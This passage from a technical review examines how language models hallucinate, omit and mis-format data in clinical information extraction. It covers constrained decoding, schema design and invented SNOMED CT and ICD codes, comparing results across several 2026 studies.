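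Fine-tuning mainly helped the largest model find more of the quotes. Its recall rose from 56% to 89%, while its precision was almost unchanged at about 88%. About 12% of its quotes were still wrong, but fewer than 1% failed to match the patient's text, so nearly all the wrong quotes were real text that didn't match what the annotators had marked.

Abumelha and colleagues penalised hallucinations during training. They used notes that medical students had written in a US licensing exam. Each of the exam's ten cases had a list of features, and the model had to find the matching words in a note or return nothing. They first fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model, in the ordinary way. In a second phase, a program compared each feature the model extracted with the experts' annotations. It added a hallucination penalty when the match was poor but the model had given its answer a high probability.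 It also penalised missed features, with a weight of 0.5 against 0.2 for hallucinations, because the model had been missing more features than it invented.

On 1,839 test notes with 20,360 annotated features, the prompted model hallucinated 3,081 features and missed 6,376. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes reduced these errors to 465 and 957. A second phase, which added a special penalty and 600 more notes, reduced them to 311 and 708. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about 95% of the total improvement, although the abstract presents the reduction of about 89% as a result of the whole framework.

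Most of these hallucinations were probably disagreements with the annotators rather than invented entities, because the program had discarded any feature it could not match to the text of the note before counting. In one case the model returned "Denies dyspnea", which was in the note, but the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing. In another, the model returned "stomach pain" where the annotation specified the middle of the stomach.

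The test notes also described the same ten cases as the training notes, so the model could have learned which findings to expect in each case. The results therefore don't show how it would perform on a disease it had not seen, which matters because a hospital's notes cover thousands of conditions.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to invent entities. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. In extraction, the risk would come from training answers that the notes don't support. For example, if a hospital used its billing codes as the answers, some notes would be paired with diagnoses they never mention, and the model would learn to add diagnoses.

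### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | What counts as an error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Item the source does not support | Doctors' judgements | 0.1% |
| Fodeh and colleagues | Quote that does not match letter for letter | Quotes the model returned | 1.9–10.2% prompted, 0.7–1.3% fine-tuned |
| Abumelha and colleagues | Feature that does not match the annotations | Features the experts annotated | 15.1% prompted, 1.5% fine-tuned |
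| Hart and Bergamaschi | False positive | All synthetic test cases | 2.4% by their count |

The same output can count as an error in one study and as correct in another. If a model writes "hypertension" where the text has "HTN", Fodeh and colleagues' test counts it as a hallucination, but a doctor would not. If a model extracts "chest pain" from "denies chest pain", the words match exactly, so the same test counts no error, although the patient has no chest pain.

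Inferred entities are harder to classify. If a note lists insulin and metformin but never mentions diabetes, and the model extracts diabetes, a strict reviewer would call this an invented entity, but another might call it a sound conclusion. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites earlier studies that reported hallucination rates of 15–35% in model-written clinical notes, and points out that such studies typically used strict criteria that don't allow for clinical inference.

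The rate of invented entities can differ twentyfold depending on whether it is measured per extracted item or per patient. If 0.1% of items are invented and each patient has 20 items, about 2% of patients have at least one invented item. A model that extracts very little can also have a low rate per extracted item because it attempts only the obvious cases.

Some studies combine several kinds of error in one score. In *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, an engineer checked four fields that the Qwen-3 model had extracted for 500 children. Any extraction with false or fabricated content scored 0%, and incomplete ones lost points in proportion to what was missing. The four fields averaged between 93.4% and 99.6%, so at most 6.6% of extractions in the lowest-scoring field and 0.4% in the highest-scoring field could contain a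 fabrication. The true rates could be much lower, because missing details also reduced the averages.

The studies also used different models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and different texts, from students' exam notes to patients' messages. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because their definitions and measures differed. To find its own rate, a hospital will have to check a sample of its notes.

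### Why omissions may matter more

Comparing hallucinations with omissions within one study avoids most of these problems, and omissions are usually more common. In the discharge summaries, the doctors found 231 omissions and 14 fabrications, or 56 if altered meanings are included. Abumelha and colleagues' final model missed 708 features and hallucinated 311. Omissions were also more common in model-written notes. Asgari and colleagues evaluated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, as described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Reviewers judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

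Omissions are also harder to find. A reviewer can check an entry for aspirin by searching the note for the word, but finding an omission means reading the whole note, which is the work that extraction was supposed to save. One passage extracted from the discharge summaries ended two lines too early and left out a suspected blockage of the small bowel. Everything in the passage was accurate, so a reader would have had no reason to look for more.

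Databases make this worse because they often treat a missing entry as a negative. If insulin is missing from a patient's drug list, a program that counts insulin users will count the patient as a non-user.

An invented value can still be more dangerous than a missing one. The study of heart artery reports classed extracting a value that nobody had measured as the most critical error. Doctors use these measurements to decide whether a narrowed artery needs treatment. A missing value might prompt someone to check the report or repeat the test, but an invented one suggests that the test has already been done.

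## Why a valid output format does not guarantee correct or uniform values

A hospital can give the language model a schema, a formal description of the output's fields, data types and permitted values, but the model can still invent measurements that fit it. For example, if the schema for heart artery reports requires a number between 0 and 1, a value of 0.85 for an artery that nobody measured would satisfy it.

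An extracted record must meet three requirements. A program must be able to read it, which for JSON means that every bracket and quotation mark is in place. Each value must have the permitted form, such as a number where the schema requires one. Each value must also be correct and written the same way in every record. Software can check the first two requirements without seeing the note, but it can't check whether a value is correct.

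For the invented discharge line, the record `{"drug": "metoprolol", "dose": "50 mg", "frequency": "BID"}` is readable and well formed, but it lists twice the patient's dose. If the next patient's record has "50mg" without the space, a search for "50 mg" will miss it.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the strictest way to enforce a schema. Before the model starts writing, software turns the schema into rules that determine which tokens could follow any unfinished answer and still lead to a valid one. Each time the model computes its token probabilities, the software takes three steps.

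1. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
2. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It picks one of the remaining tokens and works out which tokens are permitted next.

If p(y) is the model's own probability for token y, and Z is the sum of p over all permitted tokens, the new probability is

q(y) = p(y) / Z if y is permitted, and 0 if it is not

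*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls Z the feasible mass. When Z is close to 1, the model would almost always have written something permitted anyway, so the constraint changes almost nothing. When Z is close to 0, the software is choosing among options to which the model gave low probability.

The method guarantees a valid answer only if the model finishes it. An answer cut off by the length limit before the last bracket still cannot be parsed.

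### When the schema has no room for "not stated"

Suppose a schema permits only F or M in the sex field, and the note doesn't mention the patient's sex. Assume for simplicity that each value is one token. Without the schema, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "not stated", 0.03 to F and 0.02 to M. When the schema rules out "not stated", the probabilities of F and M are divided by their sum, 0.05, so F rises to 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60.

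| Value | Model's own probability | Only F and M permitted | "Not stated" also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| M | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| not stated | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

At temperature zero, the software therefore records F. If 500 notes in a registry also omitted the patient's sex and the probabilities were similar, the software would record all 500 patients as female. Nothing in the record would distinguish them from patients whose notes state that they are female. A hospital that runs its own model could log Z each time the model fills in a value and send entries with a low Z, such as this one at 0.05, to a person for review.

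Adding "not stated" to the permitted values is simpler, and it restores the model's original probabilities. But this helps only if the model chooses that option, and training tends to reward guessing instead. The prompt should also mention the option, for reasons given below.

Making the field optional is a weaker solution, because a missing sex field could mean either that the note didn't mention sex or that the model skipped the field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores three states separately: a value, an explicit null (JSON's marker for "empty") and a missing field. The scorer can detect the error when the model returns null for a value that is in the document, or returns a value where the correct entry is null. In an example from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the model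 left out an optional value it could have inferred, and the schema accepted the output.

Allowing a field to be empty doesn't stop a model from filling it too often. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), a study of clinical dictations, the reference answers used the secondary diagnosis field three times, while the model filled it 61 times. Most of the model's entries were plausible given the transcript, but the annotators had used the field more strictly. A schema defines a field's name and type, but someone still has to specify what belongs in it.

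### One dose, several spellings

A free-text field accepts any string, so constrained decoding does not control how the model writes the value. A dose of 25 mg could appear as "25 mg", "25mg", "25 milligrams" or "0.025 g". An age of 52 could appear as "52", "52 y/o" or "52 years", and the Polish doctors' "5 4/12" as "5 years 4 months", "64 months" or "5.33". All of these are valid, and all are correct apart from the rounding in "5.33". A program that counts patients on 25 mg will miss those whose records use another format, and the same note may produce a different format on the next run.

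Splitting the value into typed fields helps. A dose becomes a number and a unit from a short list, and an age becomes a whole number of years and a whole number of months. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), for example, two small models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Constrained decoding restricted them to digits, and their score on that task rose from 0 to 1.

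A typed field can also be too narrow. A field that holds a single number cannot store a range such as "40-80 mg", the kind of dose that the model in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* recorded as 80 mg. The schema would need separate fields for the lower and upper doses.

The schema can name the permitted spellings for values that come from a short list, such as dosing frequencies. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested how well three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept to such a list. The models read 320 short case descriptions and wrote a diagnosis code, a procedure code, a drug, its dose and its frequency. The prompt spelled out the schema and gave two examples, but nothing stopped the models from generating tokens that broke the schema.

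Of the 960 outputs, 854 (89.0%) followed the schema. Shen sorted the other 106 by their first error. In 54 the value was not on the permitted list, and in 48 it had the wrong pattern. Typical errors were "BD" (the British abbreviation for twice a day) instead of "BID", "qd" instead of "QD", and "CPT_74140" instead of the bare procedure code 74140. A program then sent the model a list of the invalid fields and prompted it to try again, up to three times. After these retries, 950 outputs (99.0%) followed the schema.

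Code could have fixed many of these without another call to the model. Turning "qd" into "QD" takes one instruction, and a table of synonyms can turn "BD" into "BID". This is also safer, because the model may change something else when it rewrites its answer.

Shen's checker tested only the format, so it would accept a well-formed code that doesn't exist, and Shen didn't assess whether any answer was clinically correct. The schema could also force errors. It had one flag for having checked allergies and another for having checked drug interactions, and both had to be "true". A model that returned "false" would have been asked to correct it.

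The permitted frequencies were once, twice, three or four times a day, every four or six hours, and as needed. They did not include "weekly", which is how patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate. People have died after taking it daily by mistake. If the schema forces the model to choose a listed frequency, the model could record a weekly dose as "QD" (once a day).

### What general tests of structured output found

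Several 2026 benchmarks measured format and content separately. None of the three described here used clinical notes.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. Most of the 5,324 texts were Wikipedia passages, and the rest were scanned documents and meeting transcripts already converted to text. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference. Across all the texts, every model passed the format test at least 84% of the time, but none exceeded 80.4% on value accuracy. GPT-5.4 passed the format test on nearly every Wikipedia text but got all the values right in only 49% of them.

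In one of the errors, a model returned "25 to 35" for a product's target market, which the meeting transcript gave as 15 to 35 years. Both are well-formed age ranges, so only a comparison with the transcript would show that the model's answer is wrong.

The exact score counted "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", and also marked down lists that had the right items in a different order. GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 on this measure and 0.87 on a second one that gave partial credit for shared words. The exact score is too harsh as a measure of whether the model understood the text, but it is about right for a database that needs one spelling.

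The main test put the schema in the prompt but didn't enforce it. Singh and colleagues tested enforcement separately with three models on the 115 meeting transcripts, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The team works for a company whose own model is in the ranking, though not at the top.

Ferguson and colleagues tested much larger schemas. They had six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic extract data from 35 PDFs, including credit agreements, résumés and financial reports. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. With the companies' own structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding, only 77 did. Neither method produced valid output for the financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields.

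Most of this drop came from the résumé schema, which all three companies' systems rejected in structured mode, although the models had produced 26 valid résumés from the prompt. Excluding résumés, the count fell only from 81 to 77 of 168.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Newer models have since replaced all six. In practice, a hospital should split a long schema into parts, such as one for each section of the note, and test whether the provider accepts them.

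Chavan's study, from September 2026, tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 hand-made tasks. The models followed the schema in 79% to 100% of the tasks without constraints and in all of them with constraints. Content scores also improved, rising from 0.77 to 0.99 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Some errors remained because the schema permitted them. One task called for a web search and an email, but the schema required only that the output contain at least one action. The smallest model returned only the search, with or without constraints. Another model returned both and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A medication schema that requires at least one drug would accept an output that lists one of a patient's five drugs, and would force the model to name a drug for a patient who takes none.

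### Medication leaflets and case reports

In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to convert the leaflets that come with medicines in Austria into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The program asked the model 42 questions about each leaflet, and code inserted the answers into templates. A server then checked the result against the formal rules.

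All ten test leaflets passed the server's check, and the team found no formatting errors in the answers. They then compared 36 fields for each leaflet with the leaflet's text. Twenty fields were right for all ten leaflets, but the precautions field was right for only two, interactions with other drugs for three, and side effects for four.

These three fields contain long lists, and a list counted as wrong if a single item was missing. The model may therefore have found most of the side effects despite scoring four in ten. Some errors were in grouping, as when the model listed precautions for elderly patients and for patients with kidney disease separately, although the leaflet put them in one block. Other errors could do more harm, such as interaction warnings that the model missed because they were in nested bullet points. The test also covered only ten leaflets and used a model from 2024.

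In early tests, the model had also produced doses for age groups that the leaflet didn't mention. The team reduced this by telling it to return "None" when the information was absent. But code later in the pipeline changed some of the remaining empty values to "not applicable", so a reader of those records can't tell whether the question doesn't apply to the drug or the leaflet doesn't answer it.

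Han and colleagues tested constrained decoding by running their nine language models on the Japanese case reports, first with a prompt alone and then with a schema that blocked any label outside the list of 109. For seven of the models, the relaxed F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.008. The schema ensured that every label came from the list, but the models still chose wrong labels and missed entities.

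The schema also stopped the other two models from writing out their reasoning before they answered. One model's F1 fell from 0.150 to zero, but reached 0.172 when the team let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer. All of these scores are low because none of the models had been fine-tuned for the task.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding can lower accuracy even when the schema has room for the right answer. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, argues that it can, at least for small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered short puzzles testing arithmetic, logic and similar skills, with either a prompt that asked for JSON or an enforced schema. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of valid but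 wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

The loss from enforcing the schema is smaller than it looks, because many of the correct answers in the prompt-only run were in outputs that a program couldn't use. If only usable correct answers are counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models did better with the schema enforced.

A test on calendar entries is more worrying for extraction, because the model only had to copy details from a request. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 91.5% of 200 entries right with the prompt alone but 48.0% with the schema enforced, although every output in both runs was valid. Nearly all the extra errors were in the length of the meeting, and in one case a 30-minute meeting was recorded as 180 minutes. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, a rule that would also accept 250 mg in place of 25 mg.

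Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, replied to this line of research in October with a proof that constraints do no harm under certain conditions. The prompt and any preceding reasoning must be the same with and without the constraint, and the constraint must permit the right answer. If the right answer has T tokens and Z₁, Z₂, … are the feasible masses along the way, its probability under the constraint is

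q(right answer) = p(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. The sex field breaks the second condition because it allows only F and M. The right answer is "not stated", and its probability drops from 0.95 to 0.

The same formula applies to every wrong answer that the schema permits. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing the right value, a 30% chance of a valid wrong one and a 20% chance of something unreadable, each as a single token. The constraint raises the chance of the right value to 62.5% and of the valid wrong one to 37.5%. Accuracy improves, but some failures that a program would have caught become errors that it accepts. A hospital that would have sent the unreadable answers to a person may prefer to leave them unreadable. Ray's point about valid but wrong outputs and Nguyen and colleagues' proof can therefore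 both be right.

The calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof. If a model always takes its most probable token and its answer is already valid, blocking other tokens can't change the answer. All the prompt-only calendar entries were valid, so if Ray ran the model at temperature zero, something besides the constraint must have differed. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for example about spaces or the order of the fields. The prompts may also have differed, because the template in Ray's appendix doesn't name the fields of the calendar entry, yet the prompt-only answers all had the right ones. That run presumably had a fuller prompt.

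In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt the same and tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics problems and a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. Constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. Limiting the answer to the right form, such as exactly four letters, helped much more than enforcing JSON alone, with gains of up to 17.4 points.

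Some of the gains probably overstate the benefit. The scoring counted an answer as unreadable if the model had wrapped its JSON in code-formatting marks, which a hospital's program could easily strip. The four-letter rule also repairs an answer by forcing another letter. In one example, the model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but then written "oya", and the constraint produced "oyaa". If a patient number in a note is missing one digit, a rule that requires eight digits will also force the model to add one, though it has no way to determine the correct one.

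The October paper also shows that accuracy can fall when the prompt and the grammar conflict. The team asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A hospital could make the same mistake with a prompt that asks for "BID" and a schema that permits only "twice daily".

Both sides agree that a model should do any reasoning before the schema applies. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. A model that had to answer directly in a JSON field wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a free draft before filling in the field, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. In clinical extraction, a model might need a draft to decide whether a drug was stopped during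 the hospital stay, but not to copy "25 mg".

Drafting adds a step at which the model can copy the wrong value. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen and others, 2026) describes mathematics problems in which the model reasoned freely and the constrained step then failed to put the final answer in the answer field. A discharge summary may mention the metoprolol doses that the patient took at home, received in hospital and was prescribed at discharge. All three fit the schema, but only the discharge dose belongs in the list of discharge drugs.

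## Why language models produce terminology codes that do not exist

A model can copy "25 mg" from a discharge note, but it can't copy a terminology code because clinicians don't write those in their notes. To record "MI" in SNOMED CT, the model must produce 22298006, the code for myocardial infarction, from what it learned in training, unless another program supplies it. A schema that only requires a string of digits would also accept 22298007, although no concept can have that number.

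### The parts of a SNOMED CT identifier

The code 22298006 has three parts. The first five digits, 22298, are the item identifier, which works like a serial number. The next two, 00, are the partition identifier and mean that the code stands for a concept from the international edition. The last digit, 6, is a check digit calculated from the other seven.

Countries and companies can add their own concepts, whose codes also contain a seven-digit namespace identifier for the organisation that issued them. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* includes 11000001102, which is item 1 in namespace 1000001, with partition identifier 10 and check digit 2.

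The digits in a SNOMED CT code don't describe a disease. According to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*, the international edition usually numbers entries in the arbitrary order in which they are added. Someone who remembers the code for myocardial infarction therefore can't work out the code for angina from it.

The check digit is meant to catch errors made when people retype or copy a code. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the method, which Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. It uses two fixed tables. One replaces each digit with another number, depending on the digit's position. The other combines two numbers into one, like a multiplication table, except that the order matters. For example, 6 combined with 1 gives 5, but 1 combined with 6 gives 7. The program starts with a running value of 0 and works from right to left, combining that value with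 each digit's replacement. The code passes if the final value is 0.

| Position from the right | Digit | Replacement | Running value for 22298006 | Running value for 22298007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The running value for the real code ends at 0, so the code passes, while the value for the altered code ends at 1, so it fails. Combining two different running values with the same number always gives two different results, so the two columns never match after the first row. The method therefore catches every single-digit error. It also catches every swap of two neighbouring digits.

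For any first seven digits, only one of the ten possible last digits passes the check, so a code with a random last digit would pass one time in ten.

### Why a model can write a plausible false code

A language model writes a code one token at a time. It might produce 22298006 as "222", "980" and "06". If this code often appeared next to "myocardial infarction" in the training text, each of those tokens will be highly probable. For a rarer concept, the training text may contain enough codes for the model to reproduce their general format, but too few instances of the correct code for it to reproduce the digits. The software still picks a token at every step, so the result looks like a code, but it doesn't calculate the check digit or look up the finished number.

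A reader can still recognise a misspelled term such as "hypertenson", but a code with one wrong digit either does not exist or refers to a different concept.

A language model can guess a gene symbol from the protein's name, but it has to memorise an arbitrary number. The symbol for the gene behind tumour protein p53 is TP53, while tremor is HP:0001337 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms of disease. In *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins but the right identifier for only 8.8% of the signs and symptoms. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 200 terms from the catalogue raised its score only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and it didn't help with terms outside the training set.

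What a model memorises depends on what people have published. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two large models for the identifiers of all 18,988 terms in the same catalogue. The best predictors of success were how often the identifier appeared in biomedical articles and how often curators had used the term to describe a disease. Curators had never used about 40% of the terms, and the models gave the right identifier for only 0.3% of those.

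Earlier work on billing codes found the same pattern. *AI integration in nephrology* summarises a 2024 study in which Soroush and colleagues gave four models the official descriptions of codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 33.9% of codes in ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10. Some of the codes the models gave were made up. Accuracy was higher for frequently used codes. The nephrology study itself found that ChatGPT with GPT-4 was 99% accurate on kidney-related codes, a much narrower set.

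ICD-10 codes have no check digit, so a nonexistent code can be impossible to spot without checking the code list. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), one model returned Z99.999W, which has the right general form but matches no entry.

Training a model on the whole list helps. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* used 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, and raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, however, the exact match rate was 69% after further training. A hospital would also have to retrain the model whenever the list changed.

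### Three models on discharge summaries

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produce SNOMED CT codes that do not exist. They used 272 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, 68 of which form the test set, and ran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in four setups. All three models have newer successors.

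In the first setup, the model received the note and returned every mention with its character positions and its code. The second replaced the positions with an occurrence number, such as 3 for the third "hypertension" in the note, because models are bad at counting characters. In the third, the researchers supplied the correct spans and the model only had to add codes. In the fourth, which used retrieval, the model listed the mentions, a search program found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names for each, and the model chose one.

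A code counted as nonexistent if it was not in the US release of March 2025. Each cell below gives the share of nonexistent codes among all codes the model wrote, then among distinct codes.

| Setup | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only, character positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Note only, occurrence numbers | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
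| Correct spans supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

False codes make up a smaller share of all entries than of distinct codes because models repeat real codes more than false ones. Suppose a model writes ten real codes nine times each and ten false codes once each. False codes are then 10% of the 100 entries but 50% of the 20 distinct codes. The first figure is the share of entries in a hospital's database that would contain false codes. The second is closer to how many separate errors staff would have to track down, since correcting one false code rarely fixes many entries.

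Without retrieval, between 96% and 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke a formatting rule, usually the one for the check digit. The paper's conclusion puts this at about a third, which seems to be the share among all distinct codes, including real ones. A few lines of code could therefore have rejected nearly all the nonexistent codes without a copy of the terminology.

If the models had chosen last digits at random, about 10% of their made-up codes would have passed the check. Few nonexistent codes passed, perhaps partly because a made-up code that passes often belongs to a real concept. There are 900,000 possible nine-digit codes for international concepts, and the May 2023 international edition had 364,901 active concepts, many with codes of this length. A made-up code that passes could easily be the code for an unrelated disease, and the test for existence would count it as real.

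Codes that existed were often wrong too. When the models received the correct spans, 52% of the existing codes Opus gave matched the reference, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2.

### Retired codes and codes from elsewhere

Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes that the models wrote without retrieval were retired. SNOMED CT keeps such codes in its releases and marks them as inactive, so these are in addition to the nonexistent codes. A model's training text mixes documents from many years and seldom gives the version a code belongs to. A fixed list of codes doesn't prevent this by itself. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial service, returned no nonexistent codes in the study, but 3.5% of the codes it returned were retired.

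The models also mixed codes from national and company additions to the terminology. When given the correct spans, Opus used codes from the UK's National Health Service and from Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company. Sonnet used ten such sources in the first setup. These codes are genuine, but a hospital that loads only the US edition may not be able to read them. The models made up about a dozen other namespaces that belong to no organisation.

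GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes, which identify laboratory tests and other measurements, in a field meant for SNOMED CT codes. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it once gave 787-2, which is the correct LOINC code. For the same abbreviation it also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

### Laboratory abbreviations and supplied spans

The phrases that received the most false codes were mainly short laboratory abbreviations. They included MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, all measurements of red blood cells, for every model, and the anion gap for both Claude models. These terms are among the most common in discharge summaries, but across the whole vocabulary, Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appears in the summaries and how often a model gave it a nonexistent code.

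This need not contradict Hier and colleagues' finding that frequency matters a great deal, because they counted how often the identifier, rather than the term, appears in print. Laboratories usually label their tests with LOINC codes, so the SNOMED CT number for MCHC probably appears in few texts, even if doctors often write "MCHC".

Models also produced false codes for phrases that have a real one. Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases with the most false codes for each model in the two setups where the models picked out mentions from the note alone. Between 50% and 81% of these phrases had a real code somewhere in the reference.

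Supplying the correct spans raised the share of nonexistent codes for all three models compared with the occurrence-number setup, which the researchers call a paradox. This is probably because a model working from the note alone can skip mentions. Opus missed nearly half of them and Sonnet more than two-thirds. When the spans were supplied, the prompt required exactly one code for each, including phrases the model would have skipped. It also had no option for "unknown", whereas the first setup's prompt allowed a row of zeros.

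### What happened to accuracy with retrieval

With retrieval, GPT-5.2 wrote no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model wrote one among roughly 30,000. The models had to write out the identifier of the candidate they chose, and each Claude model apparently miscopied one. This error could not occur if the model returned only the candidate's position in the list and a program filled in the code.

Two accuracy scores moved in opposite directions.

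| | F1, occurrence numbers | F1, retrieval | Overlap, occurrence numbers | Overlap, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 18.7% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

*SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest that the overlap score comes from. For each concept, the score is the number of characters that both the system and the reference link to that concept, divided by the number that either one links to it. In the paper's example, the reference links the seven characters of "CT head" to a head scan. A system that links only "CT" to the right code scores 2/7, or 0.29, and a system that links all of "CT head" to a different code scores 0. The final score is the average over concepts, so a concept that occurs once counts as much as one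 that occurs hundreds of times.

It is less clear what F1 measures here. Opus had a recall of 55% with occurrence numbers, but it gave the right code for only 45% of mentions when it received every correct span. A model is unlikely to code more mentions correctly when it also has to find them, so the 55% probably counts a mention as found even if its code is wrong. The retrieval rows seem to require the right code as well. If so, the F1 scores with and without retrieval measure different tasks, and the drop is not evidence that retrieval made the models less accurate. The overlap score requires the right code in every row, and it rose for all three models.

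It was still low, partly because the search index held only the full official name of each concept and left out the common synonyms that SNOMED CT also lists. A search for "MCHC" has little to match in a name that spells out all the words.

The reference labels are a bigger problem for the accuracy comparison. Born and colleagues work at Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they relabelled the notes with a commercial medical language engine. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the engine's labels, and the team merged the rest with the original human annotations, keeping the engine's label wherever the two overlapped. Against this reference, Emtelligent's system has an overlap score of 78%. The team acknowledges the bias and presents that score as an upper bound.

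Relabelling can make a previously correct answer count as wrong. The original annotators coded "Creat" as a creatinine measurement, but the new label is a creatinine measurement in serum, so a model that gives the original code now scores nothing. The prompts also asked for medications, which the new reference leaves out. Partial credit for concepts with similar meanings raised the score of Opus with retrieval from 14.6% to 45.4%.

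None of this has much effect on the main finding. Whether a code exists depends only on the release.

### Other vocabularies and newer models

Language models can assign codes without inventing any, even when they don't look them up. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 33 orthopaedic procedure notes. CPT is the American list of codes for billing procedures. None of the models gave a nonexistent code, though their F1 scores were only 57% to 66%. The study ran each model three times and counted a code only if it appeared at least twice, which would remove most one-off inventions. CPT is also much smaller than SNOMED CT, so the result may not apply there.

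Tests of more recent models measure how accurately they assign codes, but not how many of the wrong codes are made up. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, has a benchmark of 2,755 samples that certified coders labelled with ICD-10-CM codes. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 came first with 63.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had 58.8%, slightly less than a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalling and applying codes was thus still hard for models a generation newer than those in the SNOMED CT study.

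Letting a model look codes up makes a clearer difference. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.182 on rare codes from memory and 0.354 with tools. For one patient with appendicitis, it made 14 tool calls in 80 seconds and found both correct codes. Even with tools, about two-thirds of the rare codes it proposed were wrong.

### Dictionary linkers

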